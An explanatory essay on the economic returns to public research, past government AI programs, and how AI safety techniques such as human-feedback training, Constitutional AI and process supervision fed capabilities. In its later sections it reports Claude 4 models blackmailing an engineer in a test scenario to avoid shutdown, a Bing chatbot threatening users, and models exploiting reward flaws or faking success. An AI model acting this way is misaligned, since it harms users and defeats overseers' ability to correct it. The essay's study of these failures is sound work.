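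After an increase in nondefense research funding, business productivity, meaning the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and equipment, did not change for several years and then slowly rose. An increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1% was associated with about 0.2% higher productivity after 15 years. Part of this gain came from roads, schools and other infrastructure that state and local governments built in those years. Without that part, the effect of research was about 0.11%.

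The return follows from dividing this effect by the size of the stock. Government research capital, meaning past research spending minus what has gone out of date, averages about 6% of GDP:

return = 0.11 / 0.06 ≈ 1.8

Each dollar of research capital adds about $1.80 to GDP every year, a return of 180%. Fieldhouse and Mertens's reliable estimates range from 140% to 210% depending on the method, and their preferred estimate is 171%.

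Suppose, then, that the government puts one extra dollar into nondefense research, and take 171% as the return. GDP is $1.71 higher in the first year that the research is in use. Official statistics assume that government research loses about 16% of its value each year, so the gain is $1.44 in the second year, $1.21 in the third, and so on. A dollar in the future is also worth less than a dollar now. With a discount rate of 7% a year, the total value of all these gains is:

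1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43

The first $1.71 can take a long time to arrive, because laboratories spend the money gradually and the stock of research peaks eight to ten years after Congress votes for the increase. The government also gets back only the tax it collects, but 9 cents on each extra dollar of GDP would cover the cost in the long run, and federal taxes have historically taken much more than that. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office puts the return on public infrastructure at about 12%, and a well-known estimate for private research is 55%, including benefits to other companies.

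The results for defense research are inconclusive. Estimates for nondefense research stay around 0.11, but Fieldhouse and Mertens's defense estimates range from −0.13 to 0.20 depending on the method, and none is statistically distinguishable from zero. These results are compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. In *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier*, Ciaffi and Deleidi (2026) find that military and civil research have statistically similar effects on the economy. This means only that they could not show a difference, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

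Congress may spend more on research when science is going well, in which case productivity would have risen anyway. Fieldhouse and Mertens try to account for this by including the share prices of high-tech, manufacturing and health companies in their forecasts, since investors usually notice promising technology early. This helps, but share prices in 1960 could hardly have reflected everything scientists knew.

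Their other difficulty is that their evidence comes from a single country, the United States, over a single postwar period. When they leave out the years around the start of the space race, the result becomes much less certain, because some of the largest budget changes happened then. Their estimate also depends on how quickly research loses value. It rises from 0.11 to 0.18 if research never loses value and falls to 0.09 if research loses value twice as fast as the official figures assume.

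### Effects on companies outside the program

Other researchers have studied individual grant programs, where funding is easier to trace. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay et al., 2019) examines the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which is made up of institutes for particular diseases or organs. Committees organized by scientific topic rank the applications, and the institutes fund them largely by rank. An application can therefore miss out because it faced strong competition in its committee, while an equally good one in another committee is funded. Azoulay and his co-authors used this luck to compare otherwise similar research areas that received different amounts of funding. An extra $10 million in grants led to between two and three additional patents by private companies, about half of them for diseases other than the one the money was for. Patent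 counts are only a rough measure of spillovers, because patents vary enormously in value and most drug patents never lead to an approved drug.

Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured spillovers from the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies. They used the fact that some states add their own money when a local company wins a federal grant, so a technology whose grant winners happen to be in those states gets more funding for reasons unrelated to its prospects. They estimate that for every patent by a grant winner, other inventors produced three more, about 40% of them outside the United States. Many were in fields far from the one the grant targeted. Grants to small companies are only a small part of public research, though, and a large mission with a few big contractors might spread its knowledge quite differently.

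Public research funding can also lead companies to spend more on research. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, compared industries across rich countries over several decades, along with individual French companies. They used changes in defense research spending, which governments usually raise because of wars and threats and seldom because an industry is about to boom. When government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by 5–6%. In an industry with $100 million of public research and $400 million of private research, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend at least another $20 million. They also found gains in productivity. However, a military buildup also brings orders for weapons, and companies may do more research because they expect those orders.

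Fieldhouse and Mertens find a less lasting effect in the United States. Each dollar of defense research capital was associated with up to 85 cents more private research capital after about five years, but by year 15 private research capital was as much as 88 cents lower than it would otherwise have been. For nondefense research, the private increase peaked at only 20 cents. If these figures are right, most of the benefit of nondefense research comes from people using its results rather than from companies spending more on research.

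### Why the results differ

The large studies measure such different things that their headline numbers are hard to compare:

| Study | Kind of research | Where the effect is measured | Longest wait | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and Sampat | Wartime, mostly applied | Funded counties and fields | About 25 years | 40–50% more patents a year |
| Kantor and Whalley | Space engineering | Funded and neighboring counties | About 30 years | $0.30 of local output per dollar |
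| Corrado and colleagues | Space industry output | Whole country, through a model | 20 years | $3–5 of GDP per dollar |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Nondefense, about a third of it basic | Whole country | 15 years | $7.43 of GDP per dollar over all future years |
| Fieldhouse and Mertens | Defense, mostly development | Whole country | 15 years | Inconclusive |

The sharpest disagreement is over NASA. Fieldhouse and Mertens repeated their analysis using only changes in NASA's budget, and productivity still rose by about 0.2%. Kantor and Whalley found hardly any productivity gain from NASA. Both could be right if the benefits spread quickly across the country, as cheaper chips would have done. A bank in Iowa that bought a better computer in 1975 would add to national productivity, but not to the measured difference between manufacturing counties in California and Ohio.

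The national result may also be partly a coincidence. The largest changes in NASA's budget came within about ten years, when much else was happening in the American economy, including the building of the interstate highways. The county evidence is better at establishing cause because Kantor and Whalley can compare many counties, while Fieldhouse and Mertens have only one country. But the county evidence would not capture the kind of spillover that a general-purpose technology produces.

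The size of the spillovers probably also depends on the kind of research. Basic research, which aims at understanding rather than a product, tends to produce results that are useful to more people. It receives about 34 cents of each nondefense research dollar, compared with 6 cents of each private research dollar. Apollo, by contrast, was mostly engineering. In the American Economic Association's podcast interview *Technological spillovers* (2025), Kantor said that it "cobbled together ideas that were already existing."

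But OSRD's work was also mostly applied, and its effects were large and lasting. This may be because OSRD greatly advanced new fields such as microwave electronics, while NASA had fewer opportunities to do so. So whether a program's research is basic or applied is only a rough guide to how far its results will spread.

Secrecy could partly explain the weak results for defense research. Companies can't build on work they aren't allowed to read, whereas NASA and the NIH have offices that pass technology on. OSRD's work was also secret, but much of it became public as soon as the war ended. Fieldhouse and Mertens could not include the war years because detailed spending figures do not exist, so their defense results leave out OSRD, the most successful military research program on record.

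Fifteen years may also be too short. A study of ARPANET that stopped 15 years after the first contract would have ended in 1984, long before the commercial internet, and would have found a useful tool for a few thousand researchers.

### What an average leaves out

General-purpose technologies are rare and very large results, which averages describe badly. Suppose that one program in 100 leads to something worth $1,000 for each dollar spent, and that the other 99 return $1 each. The average is about $11, although no program returns anything close to that. An economist who studied 50 of these programs would have a 60% chance of finding no big success, in which case they would report a return of $1. If the 50 included one big success, the estimate would be about $21. In either case, the economist could measure the returns correctly without learning much about the odds for the next program.

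Fieldhouse and Mertens's method could not have credited ARPANET, a small defense program, with any growth. They assume that every dollar of nondefense research has the same effect, and they set the effect of defense research at zero when they add up the sources of growth. By their accounting, public research explains about a fifth of productivity growth since World War II but none of the temporary rise in productivity growth in the late 1990s, which many economists attribute to computers and the internet. Counting defense research would hardly have helped, because if research loses 16% of its value each year, a dollar that ARPA spent in 1969 is worth about one cent by 1994, just as the internet was becoming commercial.

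This makes the 171% a poor forecast for any single program. It can still be right as an average, because it comes from actual productivity, which includes whatever rare successes contributed within 15 years. In *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025) use their results to predict that fully funding the research in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 US law, would raise productivity by 0.2–0.4% after seven years or more. Such a prediction is reasonable for an increase spread over several agencies, if research still raises productivity as much as it has in the past, but it would be much less reasonable for one mission with one goal.

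GDP and patent counts also leave out most kinds of harm. OSRD's achievements included mass-produced penicillin, the pesticide DDT and early work on the atomic bomb, and a patent from any of these counts the same. Similarly, an AI system that makes companies more productive raises measured returns whether or not it is dangerous. A high return on public research is therefore good evidence that knowledge spreads, but it cannot show that every spillover benefits the world.

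### Large spillovers and unplanned ones

A benefit can spill over to other people and still be planned. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that most changes in federal research budgets had a specific long-term purpose, such as reducing deaths from heart disease. If the research works and people stay healthy enough to keep working, productivity may rise. That gain counts toward the 171% even though it is close to what Congress paid for. The national studies cannot separate gains like this from unexpected ones, so they are not evidence that research programs usually produce technology nobody intended.

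Studies of grants come closer to measuring unexpected spillovers, because they can compare a grant's stated subject with the resulting patents. About half of the patents that followed from NIH funding were for diseases other than the one funded, and Energy Department grants led to patents well outside their target fields. These patents were not necessarily unexpected, though, since a scientist who studies how cells divide surely expects the work to matter for more than one disease.

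Gross and Sampat also found that clusters grew most in the field that OSRD had funded, less in closely related fields, and least in distant ones. Radar research mostly led to more electronics, which an observer in 1945 could have guessed without being able to name the companies or products. If the effects of AI research spread across fields in the same way, a program to make AI models more reliable would mostly advance other work on AI models. Its managers could anticipate roughly where the capability gains would appear without having to predict what people would build with them.

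## What earlier public AI programs left behind

Governments have made AI itself the mission several times since the early 1980s. The two largest early programs, one American and one Japanese, missed their main goals. Two later American efforts, an office assistant and a series of driverless vehicle races, are better known for the companies that came out of them. None of the four was about safety, but they give some idea of which parts of a public AI program spread and which disappear.

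### Strategic Computing

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA spent about $1 billion beyond its normal budget on a program called Strategic Computing, which was supposed to produce machines that could see, hear, speak and think. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes the plan as a pyramid. Better chips would allow faster computers, the computers would run new AI software, and the software would run three military products: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a planning system for naval commanders. DARPA commissioned the book but later stopped paying for it, so it is not an official defense of the program.

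The plan's software layer fell short of its goals. DARPA wanted a general-purpose expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts and that users could adapt to any subject by adding new rules. Its contractors never built one, and the later products used software written for one subject at a time. Computer vision fell furthest short. DARPA eventually canceled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant.

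The naval planning system did work, and so did DART, a late addition that cut the time needed to plan military transport from days or weeks to hours. The Army used DART in 1990 to move a corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Other parts of the program that lasted were general tools. MOSIS, a service that DARPA had started before Strategic Computing, manufactured chips that university researchers had designed. At least 150 sites were using the Mach operating system by 1990, and Apple later built the Mac and iPhone systems partly on it.

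DARPA also helped get computers with thousands of processors out of the laboratory. They were hard to program, and the best-known manufacturer, Thinking Machines, gave up making hardware. AI now depends on this kind of parallel computing, but the chips it uses descend mostly from graphics processors for video games, so DARPA probably made little difference to their development.

Roland and Shiman think the plan could hardly have worked. Apollo's managers could schedule the assembly of a spacecraft because the parts existed or were within reach, but Strategic Computing's managers had to schedule work that depended on things not yet invented. When the vision software didn't arrive, the vehicle that needed it couldn't be delivered.

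### The Fifth Generation

Japan's trade ministry, MITI, ran its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million (Ishikawa, 1993, *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*). MITI wanted to build a computer that could draw logical conclusions from large stores of knowledge, whereas ordinary machines mostly did arithmetic. It set up a research institute, ICOT, which borrowed researchers from Japanese companies for a few years each.

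ICOT did build its computer, which had about 1,000 processors and its own programming language and operating system. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* calls it the most powerful machine in the world for processing symbols. One of ICOT's programs solved some open problems in algebra, but the main software ran only on ICOT's special machines. Uchida's *General Report of the FGCS Follow-on Project* (1994) reports that a MITI committee praised the research but concluded that it was too far from the market's needs for companies to sell products within a few years. ICOT then gave the software away and spent two more years, at ¥1.3 billion a year, rewriting it for standard computers. About 2,100 people had downloaded some of it by the end of 1994.

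Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the project was meant as basic research for the whole world to use, and that commercial success was never the goal. This is a fair answer to the complaint about products but a weaker one to the complaint about use, since researchers abroad could not run most of the software until the project was over.

The people and the way they were organized seem to have mattered more. About 30 of the Fifth Generation project's researchers moved to major universities between 1991 and 1993. The project also borrowed researchers from rival companies, which was an effective way to mix them because Japanese researchers seldom changed jobs. Odagiri and colleagues (1997), in *Research Consortia as a Vehicle for Basic Research*, considered the resulting spread of knowledge the project's most important benefit, but doubted that the project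 was a good model for later ones. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thinks its main effect outside Japan was on how governments organized research. In Europe, for example, companies and universities had previously had little contact.

The Japanese project also helped DARPA get funding for Strategic Computing. Roland and Shiman say that many members of Congress found the Japanese plan more alarming than the Soviet Union. They list the plan as one of the program's four causes and decline to guess what would have happened without it. If the plan was decisive, a Japanese program led to an American one more than twice its size, and this spillover would not appear in any study of patents.

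Both governments bet mainly on AI systems that used knowledge people had written down as rules or logic. Modern AI systems mostly learn from data instead. Within Strategic Computing, the speech recognition work was closest to the modern approach.

### How shared tests improved speech recognition and translation

DARPA stopped funding speech recognition in 1976 because it saw too little progress. Charles Wayne, a DARPA program manager, restarted the funding in the mid-1980s with a program that put evaluation first. AI had a poor reputation by then, and Church and Hestness (2019) say in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* that no other sort of program could have won funding in the United States.

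DARPA began with a task narrow enough to score, such as transcribing spoken questions about naval ships, drawn from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It paid for recordings of many speakers, with correct transcripts, and gave every team the same set for developing its system. Other recordings stayed hidden until the test. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, wrote the rules. Pallett's *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* describes a plan to use live speakers as well as recordings.

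Every team then ran its system on speech it had never heard, and the same method scored all the results. The usual score is the word error rate:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of extra words, and N the number of words the speaker said. If someone says "turn right at the next light" and the computer writes "turn write at next light," the transcript has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, an error rate of 33%.

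Afterwards the teams met, compared scores and explained their methods, so a team that had done badly knew what to copy before the next round. One DARPA director called these meetings "bake-offs." Once systems did well on one task, DARPA and NIST moved on to harder ones. NIST's *Benchmark Tests* lists news broadcasts and telephone conversations among the tasks.

The winning methods were statistical. A system estimated which of about 48 speech sounds each short segment of the recording was likely to be, then used counts of word sequences to choose between words that sound alike. Because "turn right" is much more common than "turn write," the system picked "right." Today's language models also learn from data which words tend to follow others, although they use neural networks and take far more of the text into account.

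By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognize 1,000 words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, almost as fast as people talked. Roland and Shiman report that the speech program beat its numerical targets but in 1990 still could not handle noise, stress or natural grammar.

Translation was harder to score, because a sentence can have many good translations. In DARPA's 1992 test, people answered questions about the translated texts to show whether the texts were understandable, and panels compared the translations with the originals (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993, *Evaluation of Machine Translation*). The next round scored adequacy (how much of the meaning survived) and fluency (how natural the English was). But human judges are slow and expensive. In 2002 IBM researchers published BLEU, an automatic score that counts how many short word sequences in a computer's translation also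 appear in human ones, which let teams test a new idea in minutes. According to *Evaluation Campaigns*, DARPA's annual contests in translating Arabic and Chinese into English, which began in 2001, became a main driver of statistical translation.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that DARPA had enough money and authority to make this method the norm in AI research, and that it helped move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning. The method was also convenient, because funders could see whether they were getting anything for their money, and an unknown student with a better idea could prove it by getting a better score.

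But shared tests also came from outside DARPA. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online in the late 1980s and other researchers began using them as standard tests. ImageNet, the photo-labeling contest that made deep learning famous in the 2010s, came from university researchers. Machine learning would therefore probably have adopted shared tests without DARPA. DARPA seems to have made a much bigger difference in speech recognition, where hardly anyone else was offering money.

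Nobody has measured how much of the progress came from the tests. In an article summarized by AAAI, the main association of AI researchers, Mark Liberman and Wayne credit DARPA's shared tasks, clear targets and years of steady funding. But Wayne is not a neutral judge of his own program, and they also mention growing datasets and faster computers, which would have improved the systems under almost any management. Still, a shared test can plausibly speed up research, even though it contains no new technique, because each team quickly learns what works for the others. The same could happen with a safety benchmark if developers can raise their scores by making their models more capable.

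### From CALO to Siri

In 2003 DARPA asked SRI International, a nonprofit research institute in California, to lead development of CALO, a software assistant that would learn from its user. The wider program cost $150 million over five years and employed more than 300 researchers from 22 institutions, according to SRI's *Artificial intelligence*. DARPA wanted to help military commanders manage information. But CALO's principal investigator, Bill Mark, told Xconomy for *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) that the agency had the team build an office assistant first, because offices were the one workplace all the researchers knew.

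When someone dropped out of a meeting, CALO could work out whether to cancel it, and could find another time and book a room. DARPA tested it every year on what it had learned. But it was still too rough for ordinary office computers, according to HuffPost.

At the same time, SRI was running a separate project called Vanguard to help companies such as Motorola and Deutsche Telekom plan for smartphones. Vanguard had its own assistant, which did less than CALO but was more practical. In 2007 SRI combined ideas from both in a new company, Siri. A 1980 law allowed SRI to license software it had written with government money. Apple bought the company in 2010 for a reported $150–250 million and built Siri into the iPhone the next year.

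Without CALO, a phone company would probably have released an assistant like Siri within a few years. Businesses had been selling voice assistants since 1994, with little success, but by 2007 faster wireless service, better speech recognition and the iPhone had made the idea much more practical. CALO's clearest contributions to Siri were some of the software and one of the founders, Adam Cheyer, an engineer who had spent years integrating the work of CALO's 27 teams. CALO's design probably had little influence on today's chatbots, which grew out of language models.

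### The driving challenges

A defense law for fiscal year 2001 called for a third of US military ground vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council concluded in 2002 that this was impossible, and DARPA tried offering prizes for races between self-driving vehicles. Chris Urmson, who competed for Carnegie Mellon University and later worked on Google's cars, describes the races in *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles*. In 2004 no vehicle got further than about 7 miles along a 150-mile desert course. The next year several finished, and Stanford won. In 2007 the vehicles had to drive 60 miles around a closed air base, obeying traffic rules among other moving cars. Six finished, and Carnegie Mellon won the $2 million first prize.

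The military fell far short of its 2015 target, but the races helped civilian driving a great deal. Velodyne, a maker of home stereo equipment, entered the 2005 race, decided that existing laser sensors were inadequate and invented its own. It sold the sensor to teams in the 2007 race, according to Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007). The sensor spun 64 lasers and took more than a million distance measurements a second.

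When Google started its self-driving project in 2009, its first hires were all veterans of the 2007 race, according to New Equipment Digest. That project became Waymo, which now runs driverless taxis. Shift Magazine (2019) reported former contestants among the founders of Zoox and May Mobility, two other self-driving companies.

After DARPA canceled the autonomous vehicle in its Strategic Computing program, Carnegie Mellon kept developing NavLab, a series of research vehicles first funded by the same program. In 2002, Roland and Shiman counted computer vision among the program's greatest disappointments. The field revived soon afterward, and a history written ten years later might have judged the program's vision work less harshly.

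The races probably brought driverless taxis forward by several years. Carmakers were already selling driver assistance, but Urmson says that much of the research on automated road driving had faded after 1997. The prizes were small compared with what the teams and their sponsors put in, but they gave people a reason to work on the problem at the same time and made it obvious to Google whom to hire.

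### How much of this still applies

CALO and the driving races are famous because of Siri and Waymo, so using them as examples invites the objection Higgs made to Ruttan, that he had picked winners. Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation are fairer examples because they were well known long before anyone could judge their results. Their grand designs failed, but the trained people, tests and some general tools they left behind remained useful. Most of their finished products did not remain useful, though DART was an exception.

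Around 1990, leading AI researchers persuaded a DARPA office director that his funding was crucial to the survival of their field. Private US investment in AI now far exceeds federal spending on nondefense AI research. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts the private figure at more than $109 billion in 2024 and the federal figure at about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. The two are not quite comparable, because much private investment pays for things other than research. CSIS argues that public research still matters because companies build on it.

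A new public program would therefore probably have little influence over AI hardware, much as the Pentagon lost its influence over chips once it became a minor customer. But a good public test might matter more than it used to, because there is more private money to redirect. If a test led companies to shift 1% of that $109 billion toward the skill it measured, that would be about $1.1 billion, or a third of the federal research figure. On the other hand, AI companies now write many of their own tests and keep much of their data secret, so they need the government's tests and data less than speech researchers did in 1987.

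Researchers leaving a public AI program today would probably also take different jobs than their predecessors did. Many of the Fifth Generation's researchers went to universities or back to the companies that had lent them. Today's researchers would have well-paid offers from the companies building the most capable models. Some would go there to work on safety, and others would use what they had learned to improve the models' general capabilities.

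## How AI safety research turns into capability

The best-known capability spillover from AI safety research is training from human feedback. Several of its developers wanted a way to keep AI systems doing what people intend, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT. Other areas of safety research, such as security, seem to have contributed much less to capabilities. In most areas, it is fairly easy to show that a capability followed the safety research, but much harder to show that nobody else would have produced it a few months later.

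### Training from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to do whatever earns a high score, called the reward. Unlike a game, cleaning a table has no built-in score. If an engineer writes a simple scoring rule for it, a robot will often satisfy the rule and leave the table dirty. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) instead had people supply the goal by comparing examples of the program's behavior.

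A person watched two clips of the program's behavior, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, its predicted probability that a person will prefer the first is:

P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If the reward model scores one clip a point higher than another, it predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer the higher-scoring clip. A two-point lead raises the chance to 88%. The researchers kept fitting the reward model to people's choices while the program practiced earning its rewards. With about an hour of human attention, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to describe in a scoring rule.

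Christiano and colleagues connected this work to the worry that AI systems will pursue something other than what people value. They said just as openly that reinforcement learning could spread to many more tasks if nobody had to write a reward. Their algorithm follows the same basic approach as papers from 2012 and 2014, but they made it work with large neural networks on much harder tasks.

Five years later, OpenAI's alignment team applied the method to GPT-3. This language model had learned only to predict the next word of internet text, so it often failed to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to each prompt, and the team trained a reward model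 on these rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning pushed GPT-3 toward answers that the reward model scored highly. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks that called for using only the supplied text. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for OpenAI's customers, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training a bigger model.

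Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, offer a way to put a number on such gains. If a developer trained a model with an amount of computing C, and would have needed C′ to reach the same performance without the new technique, then:

compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

For InstructGPT they estimate a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and none on many more. They worked from other people's published results and have little confidence in any single figure. Human feedback made GPT-3 far better at following instructions, but it doesn't seem to have added much to its knowledge. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests. Mixing ordinary text back into the training recovered much of the loss, but not all.

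Following instructions did not always make InstructGPT safer. It usually followed harmful instructions too, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did.

### Christiano's defense and his critics

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, using nearly the same training method on a newer model. Within two months it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and Google and Microsoft were racing to respond. Some people in AI safety concluded that their field had started the race. Christiano, who had worked on human feedback at OpenAI until early 2021, published a defense of that work in 2023.

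His main argument was that researchers have to build the basic method before they can work on its failures. Several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, use the same components as that method. He also thought that the method had mattered little to profits so far, because imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it did matter. Holding it back, in his view, would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more abrupt when they caught on. He guessed that his work from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

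Oliver Habryka, who runs a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, disagreed. He thought human feedback was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that the only other capability-focused company to have set up the same kind of training was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. (DeepMind had used human feedback for a chatbot called Sparrow, but one of the senior people on that project was Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on the method with Christiano.) Habryka also complained that safety researchers contradicted themselves, telling him first that their work on human feedback would not have happened without them, and then that the capability would have arrived regardless.

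Christiano answered that doing the work earlier let safety researchers start on the next problem earlier. His argument is consistent, but it applies equally to capability research. If training with human feedback arrived a year early, both fields gained a year, and his defense holds only if that year was worth more to safety than to capability.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the numbers than their language suggests. Habryka thought ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Once he explained that he was counting a total of $200–500 billion a year, Christiano said he would probably accept the figure, which is 2–5% of that total. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT sped up progress toward powerful AI by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated eight to sixteen. But those estimates are for the whole product. Christiano credited most of its success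 to the chat format, free access and several years of progress that the public hadn't noticed, and he expected that a version trained purely by imitation would have done about as well.

Habryka soon saw a possible test of this in the Bing chatbot that Microsoft released in February 2023. The chatbot insulted and threatened some of its users, and he took it as an example of what a company gets without human feedback. Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, and that users were manipulating the web pages it searched. Outsiders were guessing at how Microsoft had trained it, so the episode is weak evidence either way.

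InstructGPT offers better evidence. About 73% of the time, raters preferred it to a baseline that had learned only by imitation. This suggests that Christiano was a little too dismissive of what human feedback added, though raters' preferences don't show that customers would buy the model. But two other groups had published instruction-following models, FLAN and T0, in 2021. These learned from collections of standard language tasks and did worse than the imitation baseline on requests from OpenAI's customers, but they show that other people were already working on the same problem. Without the safety researchers, useful chatbots would probably have come months later, perhaps a year.

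Another criticism is that the safety benefit was small to begin with. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) lists objections of this kind, including that the method trains a model to say what people find convincing, whether or not it is true. In one early experiment, a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Christiano accepted that there would be a powerful argument against having developed the approach if it could not work at all, but he didn't think anyone had shown that it couldn't.

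Human feedback now plays a smaller part in making models more capable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model that works through problems at length before answering. Most of the reinforcement learning used problems with answers that a computer can check. DeepSeek used rewards based on preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer led the model to exploit flaws in the reward. Yet the algorithm that trained R1 is a simplified version of the one behind InstructGPT. Safety researchers didn't invent that older algorithm, which came from general research on reinforcement learning, but they did much of the early work of getting it to run on large language models. That work may turn out to be a more lasting contribution to capability than human feedback.

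### Feedback from AI models

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, and reading disturbing answers is unpleasant. In December 2022 Anthropic published a method called Constitutional AI that replaced many of these judgments with a model's own. The researchers wrote a short list of principles. The model criticized its answers and rewrote them to follow the principles, then trained on the improved versions. Next it compared pairs of answers against the principles, and its choices were used to train a reward model, as human choices had been for InstructGPT. Anthropic wanted to make models harmless without making them evasive, and to find a way to supervise AI systems that might still work when people can no longer check everything the systems do.

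The same procedure works for any quality that a model can judge. To train R1 for general helpfulness, DeepSeek had its earlier model V3 judge pairs of answers, four times per pair and in random order. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner, about 66,000. In its report on V3, DeepSeek credits Anthropic's method by name, so a competitor used a technique from a safety paper on harmlessness to make its own model more helpful.

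DeepSeek would probably have started using AI feedback before long even if Anthropic had published nothing. In the same month that Anthropic published its method, academic researchers released Self-Instruct, in which a model writes its own practice instructions and answers. Training small models on the output of large ones was an even older idea, and Davidson and colleagues estimated that one version of it improved models about as much as using ten times the computing power would. Anthropic's contribution was to let a written principle steer the feedback, and companies that wanted cheaper training data had good reason to try something similar.

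*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent work of this kind. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well, but this cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Examples that also explained the reasons for behaving well cut it to about 3%, and adding more of them reduced it to about 1%.

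They got the same result with much less data by training on a quite different kind of material, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit a section of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. This took about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 85 million for the larger set of scenarios. When the team left out the rewriting, the rate of bad behavior was 19%, so nearly all of the benefit depended on the model's own feedback.

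The results that Kutasov and colleagues discuss all concern alignment, so they don't show whether this made Claude more capable. Some of what they learned could carry over to capabilities. For instance, they found that a model absorbs new facts better from ordinary documents than from chat transcripts, which would be just as useful to a company teaching a model chemistry. But developers already train models mainly on documents, so the extra gain would probably be small.

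### Rewarding correct reasoning steps

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through bad reasoning. If training rewards only the final answer, it also rewards the bad reasoning, and a model might learn shortcuts that people would never approve. Process supervision is meant to prevent this by having someone judge every step.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to mark each step of about 75,000 solutions by a version of GPT-4 as good, bad or neutral. They trained a second model to predict these marks and graded each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that its steps were right. A solution with ten steps, each 95% likely to be right, would score 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. They then had GPT-4 solve each problem many times and chose the solution with the highest grade.

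In a talk titled *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, Lightman (2023) reported that a grader trained on feedback about each step picked a correct solution to 78.2% of 500 hard competition problems. A grader trained only on final answers did so for 72.4%, and taking the most common answer was right for 69.6%. The step-by-step grader also did better on science and math exams too recent for GPT-4 to have seen. OpenAI published all 800,000 step labels. Davidson and colleagues estimate that this sort of feedback improves results on one math test about as much as using eight times the computing.

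Safety researchers often use the term "alignment tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a model safer. Lightman and colleagues described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, since it made the model better at math while keeping its reasoning closer to what people would endorse. They thought this was good news because companies would want to adopt the method. But a funder who worries about capability spillovers would count the improvement in math as one.

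This may not have been safety research in the first place, though. Lightman worked on a team called MathGen, and in his talk he said the group's core question was how to get more mathematical reasoning out of language models. Alignment came up at the end, among the implications. Jan Leike, who then led much of OpenAI's alignment work, was a co-author, so there was some safety interest. But OpenAI would almost certainly have paid for better math even if no one had mentioned safety.

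Today's reasoning models seem to owe less to the method than its 2023 success would suggest. DeepSeek rewarded an early version of R1 only for correct final answers in a set format, and its score on a difficult high school math contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek had also tried grading individual reasoning steps but gave up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) gives the reasons: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one is correct, and training a model against a learned grader teaches it to exploit the grader's errors.

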